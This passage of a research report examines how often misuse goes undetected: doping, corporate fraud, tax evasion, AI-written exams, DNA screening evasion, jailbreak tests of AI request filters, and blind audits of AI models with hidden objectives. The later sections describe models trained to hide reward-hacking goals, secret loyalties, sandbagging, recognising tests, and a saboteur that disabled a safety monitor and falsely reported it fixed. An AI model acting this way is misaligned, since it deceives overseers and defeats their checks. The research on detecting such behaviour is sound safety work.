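The answers about supplements support the higher figures, because Petróczi and colleagues' model implies that only 8.6% of athletes in Doha used supplements, which is hard to believe. But losing count can't be the whole explanation, because in a later study by James and colleagues the two methods gave similar rates for a type of supplement (63% and 59%) and very different rates for doping (13% and 55%).

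In Daegu, the survey estimates are clearly higher than the rate of positive tests. Even the lowest estimate is more than 40 times that rate, and the bottom of its confidence interval, 9.7%, is more than 20 times that rate. In Doha, the lowest estimate is only three times the rate of positive tests, and its confidence interval extends down to 1.8%, so on that analysis there might be no gap between the survey and the tests.

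Other evidence suggests doping rates below those in the 2018 study but well above those found by testing. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies and estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in surveys covering several sports had doped in the past year. Those surveys included school and regional athletes, who may dope less than world-championship competitors. Long-term blood records, which do not depend on athletes answering honestly, also suggested a rate of about 14%.

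Careless answers could explain part of the difference. In the studies that checked, an average of 29% of respondents did not follow the instructions. Random answers pull a randomized-response estimate towards 50%. Ulrich and colleagues calculated that if 20% of athletes had answered at random, their estimates would have changed by less than two percentage points. The change is small because the estimates were already close to 50%. Random answers would matter more if the true rate in Daegu was 14%, but 44% of the athletes would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate of 30%. Automatic yes answers would have a larger effect, and about one athlete in seven giving them would be enough to produce the same estimate. Removing the fastest answers should have eliminated most automatic yes answers.

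Even a perfect survey would not show how likely a drug test is to detect doping. Sagoe and colleagues point out that a test can find a drug only until the body clears it, whereas the surveys cover a year. An athlete who doped from January to March could truthfully report it in an August survey and still pass an accurate test that month. Some of the gap between survey estimates and positive tests is therefore due to the timing of tests, which unannounced testing during training could change.

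The surveys provide the measured rates of doping that the doping game lacks, but they rarely show how much doping the tests prevent. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found no difference in doping between sports that the US anti-doping agency considers high-risk and low-risk. Athletes in the highest-risk group typically face the most tests and must name an hour every day when testers can find them. The extra testing may have reduced their doping to the level of other sports, or the agency may have misjudged the risks. Surveys before and after a change in testing would help distinguish these explanations.

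### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen exposed

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after US prosecutors charged it with a crime over its work for the energy company Enron. All its clients had to find new auditors. A new auditor has a strong reason to report an old fraud quickly, because any fraud it leaves in the accounts may later look like its own mistake.

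*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this sudden scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Suppose new auditors expose 90 frauds among 1,000 former Andersen clients, while ordinary checks expose 30 among 1,000 other companies. If both groups had the same number of frauds, ordinary checks missed at least 60 and so detected at most a third. The new auditors may also have missed some frauds. If each group had 120, ordinary checks detected only a quarter.

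Dyck and colleagues concluded that only about one-third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They also concluded that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a confidence interval of 7 to 14%. Earlier research had put the figure between 10 and 18%, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*.

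The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which is reasonable to doubt because Andersen had approved Enron's accounts. If its clients committed fraud 1.5 times as often, the same three-to-one difference would imply that ordinary checks detect half of all fraud. New auditors eager to blame their predecessor might also have treated honest errors as fraud. Either problem would make hidden fraud look more common than it is, while frauds that the new auditors missed would have the opposite effect.

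If the estimate of one-third is right, the formula p ≥ G/(G + L) implies that fraud is profitable on average unless the loss from being caught is at least twice the gain. But the estimate, like the case histories, leaves out companies that avoided fraud because of the risk of being caught.

### Expert forecasts of what safeguards achieve

Doping and fraud are common enough to measure with surveys, but nobody can survey the perpetrators of a catastrophe that has not happened. Researchers instead ask experts how likely such a catastrophe is and how much a safeguard would help. Surveying more athletes gives a more precise doping rate because each athlete knows whether he or she doped. Experts can only give their judgement about a future epidemic, so surveying more of them gives a more precise estimate of what experts believe but does not measure the risk itself.

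The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of whether AI language models might help people cause epidemics. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It had invited about 1,500 experts, so those who took part may not be typical.

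The median expert put this risk at 0.3%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also kept model parameters private and protected models against attempts to bypass their refusals, and major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about 90% of the added risk. They were told to assume the measures were in place, so their answers cannot show whether governments and companies would adopt them or whether they would work.

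*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which models an attack by a lone individual, gives similar figures. It estimates that the annual risk of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped with planning attacks and raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus like influenza by ten percentage points. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the report and gave similar medians, though with great uncertainty. Their agreement is limited support for the estimate because they were responding to it.

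The medians also hide large disagreements. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a follow-up survey of 77 forecasters and experts. The median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, this time for an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. But a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so the median is not an estimate of misuse alone.

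The follow-up also compared respondents' predictions with the results of a real experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some of them without their biological safeguards. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

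Most respondents in the 2025 study expected AI to match a leading team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Respondents in the follow-up made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much practical help AI gave beginners. The laboratory result is now out of date because much stronger models have appeared since mid-2025.

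Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the laboratory results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. This convergence may partly reflect imitation, because the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts.

Events in 2028 will do little to show whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. A year without such an outbreak has a probability of 99.7% in the first case and 98.5% in the second, so it would barely favour the lower figure. Forecasts about frequent events are easier to check. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel about the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31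 billion if it was rapid. The FBI's next annual total will show which was closer, though it will omit unreported losses. The same panel put the chance that two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 at about 25% if AI progress was rapid, but no comparable yearly count exists to check that forecast.

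## Controlled experiments on detection and deterrence

Experimenters can raise the chance of being caught for some people and not for others, then compare how the two groups behave. They can also plant cases of misuse among ordinary activity and count how many the checkers find. Because they know how many cases they planted, they can also work out how many the checkers missed.

### Random tax audits in Denmark

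In 2007 and 2008 the Danish tax authority, SKAT, ran an experiment on more than 40,000 taxpayers. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010; later version in Econometrica, 2011) analyses the results. SKAT thoroughly audited a random half and audited none of the other half, even those whose returns would normally have attracted an audit. Those chosen for audit did not know it when they filed, so the audits measured what they hid under ordinary enforcement.

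People hid 0.3% of the income that someone else had also reported to SKAT, such as wages and bank interest, and 37% of the income that only they reported, such as a self-employed plumber's takings. Since 95% of all income fell into the first category, these rates imply that people hid about 2% of their income overall.

This is surprisingly little for a country that audited only 4.2% of individual taxpayers and rarely fined them. If the penalty equals the tax evaded, the deterrence threshold worked out earlier is 50%. Kleven and colleagues explain the puzzle by pointing out that a taxpayer does not face a single detection probability. Someone who hides takings leaves SKAT with nothing to compare the tax return against, but someone who hides wages contradicts the employer's report, and routine matching of the two finds the difference. In their model, a taxpayer stops hiding more income when

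p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1,

where p is the detection probability, θ is the penalty as a share of the tax evaded, and ε is the percentage by which p rises when the hidden amount grows by 1%. Suppose p is 5% and the penalty equals the tax, so θ is 1. Then ε must reach 9 before the taxpayer stops. While there are still takings to hide, ε is low and hiding more pays. It jumps once the taxpayer has hidden all the takings and would have to start on the wages.

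SKAT did not randomly choose whose income third parties would report, so the difference between 0.3% and 37% is not itself an experimental result. People who want to hide income may choose work where nobody else reports it. But the gap is very wide, and 37% is a minimum because even a thorough audit misses some hidden income. The most likely explanation is that a second record, kept by someone who does not gain from the cheating, deters it even where inspections are rare.

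The record-keeper's independence matters. Earlier work by three of the same economists found that large firms with verifiable business records cannot sustain a conspiracy with their staff to under-report pay, but small firms and firms working off the books may be able to. The resellers who gave Chinese laboratories access to Claude presumably also had customer records, but they had little reason to share them with Anthropic.

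In the second stage, SKAT varied the chance of an audit and told people about it. A month before the 2008 filing deadline, it randomly split employees into three equal groups. It wrote to the first group that it would certainly audit their next return, wrote to the second that it would audit half of the people in their group, and sent the third no letter. The letters reminded people that they could still correct their returns. The warnings raised self-reported income, and warning of a certain audit raised it more than warning of a 50% chance did. People whom SKAT had audited the year before also reported more, which suggests that the audit had raised their estimate of the chance of being caught.

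The letters were randomly assigned, so this is strong evidence that a higher probability of detection reduces cheating. It also supports announcing inspections in advance. It does not settle Tsebelis's argument that inspectors relax once people comply, because SKAT fixed the audit rates for the experiment and the letters covered a single filing season.

### Exam answers from invented students

SKAT's auditors examined every item on a return, looking for hidden income. Many checkers have another job to do and may overlook misuse they are not expecting.

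Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tested this at the University of Reading in England. In the summer of 2023 they entered 63 exam submissions written entirely by GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, under 33 false student identities. Students in the five psychology modules took these exams at home and were allowed to use books and the internet but not AI. The markers did not know about the study, and the AI submissions made up about 5% of what they marked.

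Markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI-written submissions, so 94% went undetected. Only two of the four reports mentioned AI. The researchers did little to disguise the model's writing, only removing reference lists and formatting the essays. The markers had guidance on signs of misconduct, such as answers that seemed too good or cited irrelevant work, and nearly all said afterwards that they had been aware of the threat AI posed to exams. The submission system also compared each essay with a large database of existing texts, but a newly generated essay has no original to find, and markers flagged none of the 17 AI essays.

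The AI submissions also scored higher than those of real students, by a little more than five percentage points on average, or just over half a degree classification. Only 16% of student submissions beat the typical AI mark. The exception was a final-year module, where the AI did worse than most students, but the researchers entered only three AI submissions there.

The advantage over honest students may have been larger than these figures suggest, because some of the real students may have used AI too. The detection rate is less certain, because four detections in 63 are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 15%, and the experiment tested only one model in one department.

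At a detection rate of 6%, cheating is unprofitable on average only if the penalty is at least about 15 times the gain. Expulsion may well be that severe, and a university can still expel a student who has cheated successfully for years. Detection in the Reading test was very poor, but the advantage from cheating was real without being decisive, so deterrence is still possible if someone can prove the offence.

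### Markers who were looking for AI

Later experiments tested whether checkers do better when they know that some of the work may come from AI. Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, gave markers at two British universities genuine student work, versions modified by ChatGPT, and work produced by ChatGPT alone. The markers generally could not tell them apart, but suspicion changed how they marked. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance on Medical School Essay-Style Concept Appraisal*, assessors correctly identified the source of an answer in 36 of 68 cases (53%), little better than chance.

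NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* describes an experiment in which 43 markers graded 472 scripts, took a short course on recognising AI-written work, and then graded another 472. At most levels of study they found more of the AI answers after the course, but they also wrongly accused more students. The signs they had learned to look for were common in the work of weaker students. The training seems to have made markers more suspicious without giving them a reliable way to tell AI-written work from students' own, which is another example of low distinguishability.

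The size of the advantage varied with the task and the model. Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, submitted AI answers to take-home algorithms exams at ETH Zurich for blind grading. GPT-4o failed, while OpenAI's o1-preview, released four months later, passed. Wani, Liem and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content in Digital Health*, found that ChatGPT averaged 88% on multiple-choice questions at an Australian university but 7% on assigning diagnostic codes to clinical scenarios. The models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are a poor guide to what a student could achieve with a current model.

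The Zurich team also found that unedited AI answers were easy to recognise by their layout, so it made small changes before submitting them. Unedited answers had gone unnoticed at Reading, perhaps partly because the markers there had no particular reason to wonder whether AI had written them, whereas the Zurich team knew which answers came from AI.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found a case where misuse was penalized. Since 2023, applicants to a competitive American master's programme in public policy have had to sign a statement that they did not use AI to write their essays. The researchers ran nearly 7,500 applications through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. It flagged virtually no essays from before the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing. In the 2025 admissions cycle, it flagged at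 least one essay from 56% of applicants.

The admissions office had no system for detecting AI-written essays, so the researchers tested whether its staff could recognise them unaided. Given one AI essay and one human essay, an admissions officer would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected. After controlling for about 400 other measures, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission 1.5 percentage points lower, or about 3.5 points lower for a typical AI user. This comparison was observational, unlike the test of the officers, so unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of the gap.

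The 56% figure suggests that this penalty deterred few people, and it could hardly have deterred more, because applicants had no way of knowing about it. The Danish letters worked by telling people that an audit was likely, whereas these applicants signed a ban that nobody was systematically enforcing.

Detection software appears to do much better than unaided readers, but a university may still struggle to act on the results. Scarfe and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew its detector, which recognised only 26% of AI-written text, and that GPTZero advised universities at the time not to use its results to punish students. A detector's score gives a student nothing to examine or rebut, unlike a copied paragraph shown next to its source.

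Grades give weak evidence of the effect on a larger scale. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026) reports an analysis of marks for more than 500,000 students at a university in Texas. The number of A grades in certain courses had risen by nearly a third since ChatGPT appeared, and the rise was most common where students did written work at home. Undetected AI use would produce that pattern, though permitted use would also raise grades.

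### AI-redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order are an important checkpoint against biological weapons. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls DNA synthesis a choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material. The companies use software to screen orders for matches to proteins or organisms of known concern. Once AI tools could design new versions of existing proteins, it made sense to test whether the software would detect them.

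In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with industry to test whether four commercial screening systems would recognise AI-altered versions of known dangerous proteins. Thousands of these variants passed undetected, out of a total of more than 75,000 according to heise online's news report *Study*. *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page by Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who took part in the study, notes that developers had not necessarily designed their screening methods to detect engineered sequences.

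The team and the companies then updated the software. In a second trial, it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

The remaining 3% does not measure the chance that an attack would succeed, because the variants were computer predictions and nobody knows how well the resulting proteins would work. An attacker would also need the laboratory skill to use them. But the 97% may overstate the tools' ability, because it measures their performance against the kind of redesign the team had thought to try. In a comment collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert noted that companies screen for known proteins of concern, and that predicting dangerous proteins that do not yet exist remains a significant challenge. A record of past threats cannot contain such proteins, even if the software gets better at matching altered versions of known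 ones.

Even so, in the DNA study Wittmann and colleagues looked for the weakness themselves and reported it together with a repair, which seldom happens in the case histories. Volkswagen's regulators, for example, learned that their test was predictable only after years of cheating. Finding and repairing weaknesses this way suits safeguards that run on software, since a company can update a screening tool much faster than a government can renegotiate an inspection treaty.

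### Filters on requests to AI models

AI developers run similar tests on the filters that screen their customers' requests. Anthropic's filters, called constitutional classifiers, are AI models trained on a written set of rules, or constitution, to recognise and block dangerous exchanges. Testers known as red teamers try to get past the filters. They look above all for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that makes the protected model answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

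A filter can fail by letting attacks through, by refusing legitimate requests, or by needing so much computing power that the developer is reluctant to run it. Reducing one of these problems usually makes another worse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), report on all three.

| | *Constitutional Classifiers* | *Constitutional Classifiers++* |
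|---|---|---|
| **Resistance to attack** | The filters blocked a diverse set of attacks, including kinds absent from their training. | Testers found no universal jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. |
| **Refusals** | The refusal rate rose by 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations. | The system refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. |
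| **Extra computing** | Moderate | 3.5% of what the previous generation needed |

The later system saves computing power by working in two stages. A very simple classifier checks every exchange while the model is writing its answer, and a larger one, adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5, serves as the second stage. Most requests are harmless, so the larger classifier is needed much less often.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests. If 100 of the million are misuse, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of the refusals must be mistakes, compared with 9,999 for the imaginary filter in that example. A developer can run a filter with this refusal rate on all its traffic without driving customers away. The two refusal figures in the table are not directly comparable because one is an increase across whole conversations and the other is a share of single requests.

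The result on attacks covers only universal jailbreaks, which are defined strictly. A technique that answered seven of the eight questions would not count, and neither would one that answered all eight with 40% of the detail. Someone who needs the answer to a single question does not need a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also set the standard that its own filters passed, although the standard is explicit enough for others to criticise.

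These filters screen for requests with recognisably dangerous content, so MiniMax's data-analyst prompts would not have triggered them. A filter's high accuracy against one form of misuse is therefore weak evidence that it works against another.

### Decisive stakes and state adversaries

Researchers could run all these experiments because the possible harm was small or reversible. SKAT could collect the unpaid tax, the invented students received no degrees, and the dangerous proteins were computer designs. Researchers cannot randomly give some governments a chance to gain a decisive advantage and then see which of them cheat. The people in the Danish experiment knew that the tax authority would still be there the following year, so the result cannot show how they would have responded if the hidden income had put them beyond the authority's reach.

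There is weak evidence that the response to detection weakens among people with more resources. Kleven and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in Minnesota that also sent taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Those with the highest incomes reported less income after the warning, although the difference was not statistically significant. Wealthy taxpayers can hire advisers, and Kleven and colleagues note that tax preparers already adjust how aggressive a return is to the audit risk the client will accept. A state can employ far more expertise and spend years studying the inspectors.

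The measured effect of the Danish letters was also an average across thousands of people, many of whom may have ignored them. The average matters to a tax authority because it determines revenue, but it is little help in predicting whether any one government would refrain from misuse.

Tests of filters have a similar limit, since red teamers stop when the time or the budget runs out. If they attack a filter for 3,000 hours without success, the true rate could still be as high as one success per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. An amateur working ten hours a week would need almost two years to put in 1,000 hours, but an agency with 100 full-time staff would need less than two days, and its staff may be more skilled than the red teamers. Each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker and close the account, but a well-funded attacker can open new accounts, as the operation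 attributed to Alibaba did.

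## Blind audits of AI models for hidden loyalties

Researchers can test the people who check AI models by giving them a model trained to serve an interest that its users don't know about, and seeing who discovers it. Researchers tested exam markers in a similar way, by planting problems.

### Why a secret loyalty is an extreme case

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the term "principal" for the person or group that a secretly loyal model serves. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful person. Customers and regulators can object if a developer openly instructs its model to favour the company, but not if they don't know about the loyalty.

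Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the position paper, distinguishes loyalties by how often they operate and how much they leave to the model's judgement. A model with a narrow loyalty might recommend a particular supplier whenever a defence ministry asks about radios. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help its principal in every task and choose the means itself.

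Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves normally almost all the time, including during tests. Its users, like Crypto AG's customers, would have a product that appeared to work. Volkswagen's software recognised a test by its published pattern of speeds, but a capable model could use anything in a conversation to judge whether it was facing an auditor.

The gain could also become decisive. A principal gains influence wherever people use the model, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that this gain grows as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. If the model helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. By the time anyone noticed, the principal might be too powerful to punish. An audit before release is attractive because it comes before most of the gain. If it finds a loyalty, the developer can withhold the model,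 whether or not anyone can punish the principal.

Kwon and colleagues' example of a deployed model is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It sometimes searched online for Musk's position on an issue before giving an opinion, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). xAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, but knew who had made it and looked for a view that matched the company's. xAI changed the model's standing instructions within a week of the release, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Grok is a weak example of a secret loyalty, because nobody has shown that anyone intended the behaviour and the searches soon revealed it. But it shows that a widely used model can defer to one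 person without any announced policy.

### The 2025 auditing game

In a blind audit, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and keep a record of it. They usually also train the model to deny the behaviour. They then give auditors the model, a fixed set of tools and a time limit, but do not say what they changed. Some audits include unaltered models to see whether the auditors raise false alarms. The researchers then compare the auditors' conclusions with the record.

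Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential audit of this kind in 2025. They used a version of Claude whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are AI systems that grade another model's answers during training. It tried to do this by exploiting the reward models' supposed biases. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers had invented about 52 of these biases, including one that favoured chocolate in recipes whether or not it belonged there. An auditor therefore had to find the odd behaviours and work out what connected them.

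Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its parameters and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

The result suggests that access matters, but only four teams took part, and all of them examined the same model. Three successes in three attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and one failure is little evidence of how other teams would have done with the same access.

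One successful technique exploited a gap in the model's training. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to hide its objective when answering as an assistant, but not when writing the user's side of a conversation. When auditors made it write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the objective.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the same task to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used this game while developing the agents.

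### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

Testing on a single altered model cannot show which auditing methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 altered models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others include constant flattery and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

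Sheshadri and colleagues taught half of the models their behaviour through example conversations and half through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method on half of each group and a stronger one on the rest. Before this second round of training, models taught through documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those taught through conversations to about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

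The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. If any guess matched the hidden behaviour, the investigation counted as a success.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model continue a plain text | 58.0% |
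| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts that supply the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester that holds probing conversations | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI model to write up to 100 prompts at a time, and none of them looked inside the model being audited. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the agent neglected them. In two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could make the audited model continue a plain text, it never tried.

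Some tools made the agent worse at auditing. Models adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. The agent could also misread good evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

Success depended heavily on how a model had been trained. Averaged across tools, the agent identified 51.3% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents and hidden with the weaker method, but only 22.2% of those learned from conversations and hidden with the stronger one. In this harder group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. Even the best tool's 58% success rate came mainly from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. Its average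 on the others works out at about 31%. Someone installing a real loyalty would have good reason to choose the training that makes it harder to find.

Repeating an audit helps less than the average success rate suggests. Ordinary conversation exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. At that rate, four attempts would find the bias about 23% of the time, compared with 83% if every attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of success. A different tool, an "activation oracle" (an AI model trained to describe another model's internal activity), helped the agent find the same bias in 14 of 16 attempts.

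These rates probably overstate how well the agent would find a secret loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues list the pro-Russian loyalty among the behaviours that ordinary conversation often failed to reveal, because it appeared only in certain discussions. AuditBench also contains no innocent models, and a successful investigation can include nine wrong guesses, so it cannot show how often an auditor would accuse an innocent model. On the other hand, the agent ran on a model that was not Anthropic's strongest even at the time, and a current model might use the tools better.

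### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

Anthropic also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes five altered versions of Claude. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were harmless. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

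The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time if he had tossed a coin for each. He estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company, and a less than 50% chance for each harmless model.

The automated tester's overall reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated faults. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. One of the models had disabled the detection rules of a safety monitor it was supposed to repair, and then reported that the monitor was fixed.

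Treutlein and colleagues treat this as a basic test, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit. Some stated their aim in their written reasoning, and they also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. A model would be much harder to catch if it made only plausible mistakes, because no single conversation would prove sabotage, or if it behaved well whenever it recognised a test. An audit that missed these saboteurs would be nearly useless, but catching them is little evidence that an audit would find a loyalty someone has tried to hide.

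The conditions did make it harder than usual to pick out the saboteurs, because even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. The saboteurs would have stood out clearly among better-behaved models.

### Conversation, internals and training records

Auditors can question a model, examine its internal activity or search its training data. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats these approaches as complementary, and each can miss things that another would find.

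| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | How the model behaves in the situations auditors try | Auditors may never try the right situation, and the model may recognise a test |
| **Internals** | Information the model uses but does not state | Auditors need the parameters, and the tools can give false explanations |
| **Training records** | Where a behaviour came from, even if it never appears during the audit | Records may be incomplete or disguised, and the developer usually holds them |

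In experiments, auditors who just talked to the model have missed loyalties that it acts on only under narrow conditions, while auditors who checked the training data have found them.

Talking to models has also failed to expose those that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team make such models and another try to find them. None of the ten detection methods worked reliably. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and a single auditing team are too few to estimate a detection rate, and warn against trusting methods that succeed only after the auditors know the answer.

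Reading a model's internals could reduce auditors' need to find the right question to ask it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one AI model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct that activity from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A good reconstruction requires a description that preserves much of the information. AI agents with this tool solved a version of the 2025 auditing game without access to any training data.

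Earlier success at this game had depended on training data more than it seemed. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, a tool for reading a model's internals helped when the researchers had trained the tool on the same data as the altered model, but failed when the tool's training data left out the documents that gave the model its hidden objective. The tool may therefore have worked partly by indirectly searching those documents.

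The verbal descriptions can be wrong. For example, the description of a text about a royal dynasty might include a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. They also used the descriptions to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests. In ten of 16 evaluations, they found internal signs of recognition in more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it recognised the test. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested.

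Another approach is to help a model describe how it has been altered. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to do this, using hundreds of models with known alterations. An agent using the add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench investigations. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool, but the best earlier tool scored 58% in Sheshadri and colleagues' revised results, so the improvement may be slight. On a copy of the model from the 2025 game, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective behind them.

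The add-on also worked less well when the model the researchers used to train it already had the behaviour. For two such behaviours, the share of answers that described them fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This would matter if an insider introduced a loyalty early in development, because auditors might have no clean earlier version to start from.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that retrains a limited part of the model on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, the method brought out hidden behaviours even though the auditors did not know what triggered them. Nobody has yet properly compared it with other auditing methods.

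Searching training records avoids the problem of triggers, but auditors still have to look in the right place. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment, agents that could search only the earliest stage of training found the crucial documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they assumed the problem had arisen later and searched there. Records can also look harmless. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in code, and someone reading the models' training data might have noticed nothing wrong. Their add-on exposed the behaviour at least once in seven of the nine models.

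### Do defenders have the advantage?

A loyalty must benefit somebody, and Kwon and colleagues think this gives defenders somewhere to start. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, develops the idea by comparing secret loyalties with harmful aims that a model acquires by accident. It gives five reasons why loyalties should be easier to defend against:

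- Defenders can install loyalties in their own test models and study the traces this leaves.
- An attacker would probably have to instruct AI research systems in ordinary language, and defenders can monitor those instructions.
- A principal is unlikely to compromise every leading developer, so models from different companies can check one another.
- Catching a principal once may prevent further attempts.
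- The list of plausible principals is short, with perhaps 25 of high priority, or 500 to 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training systems.

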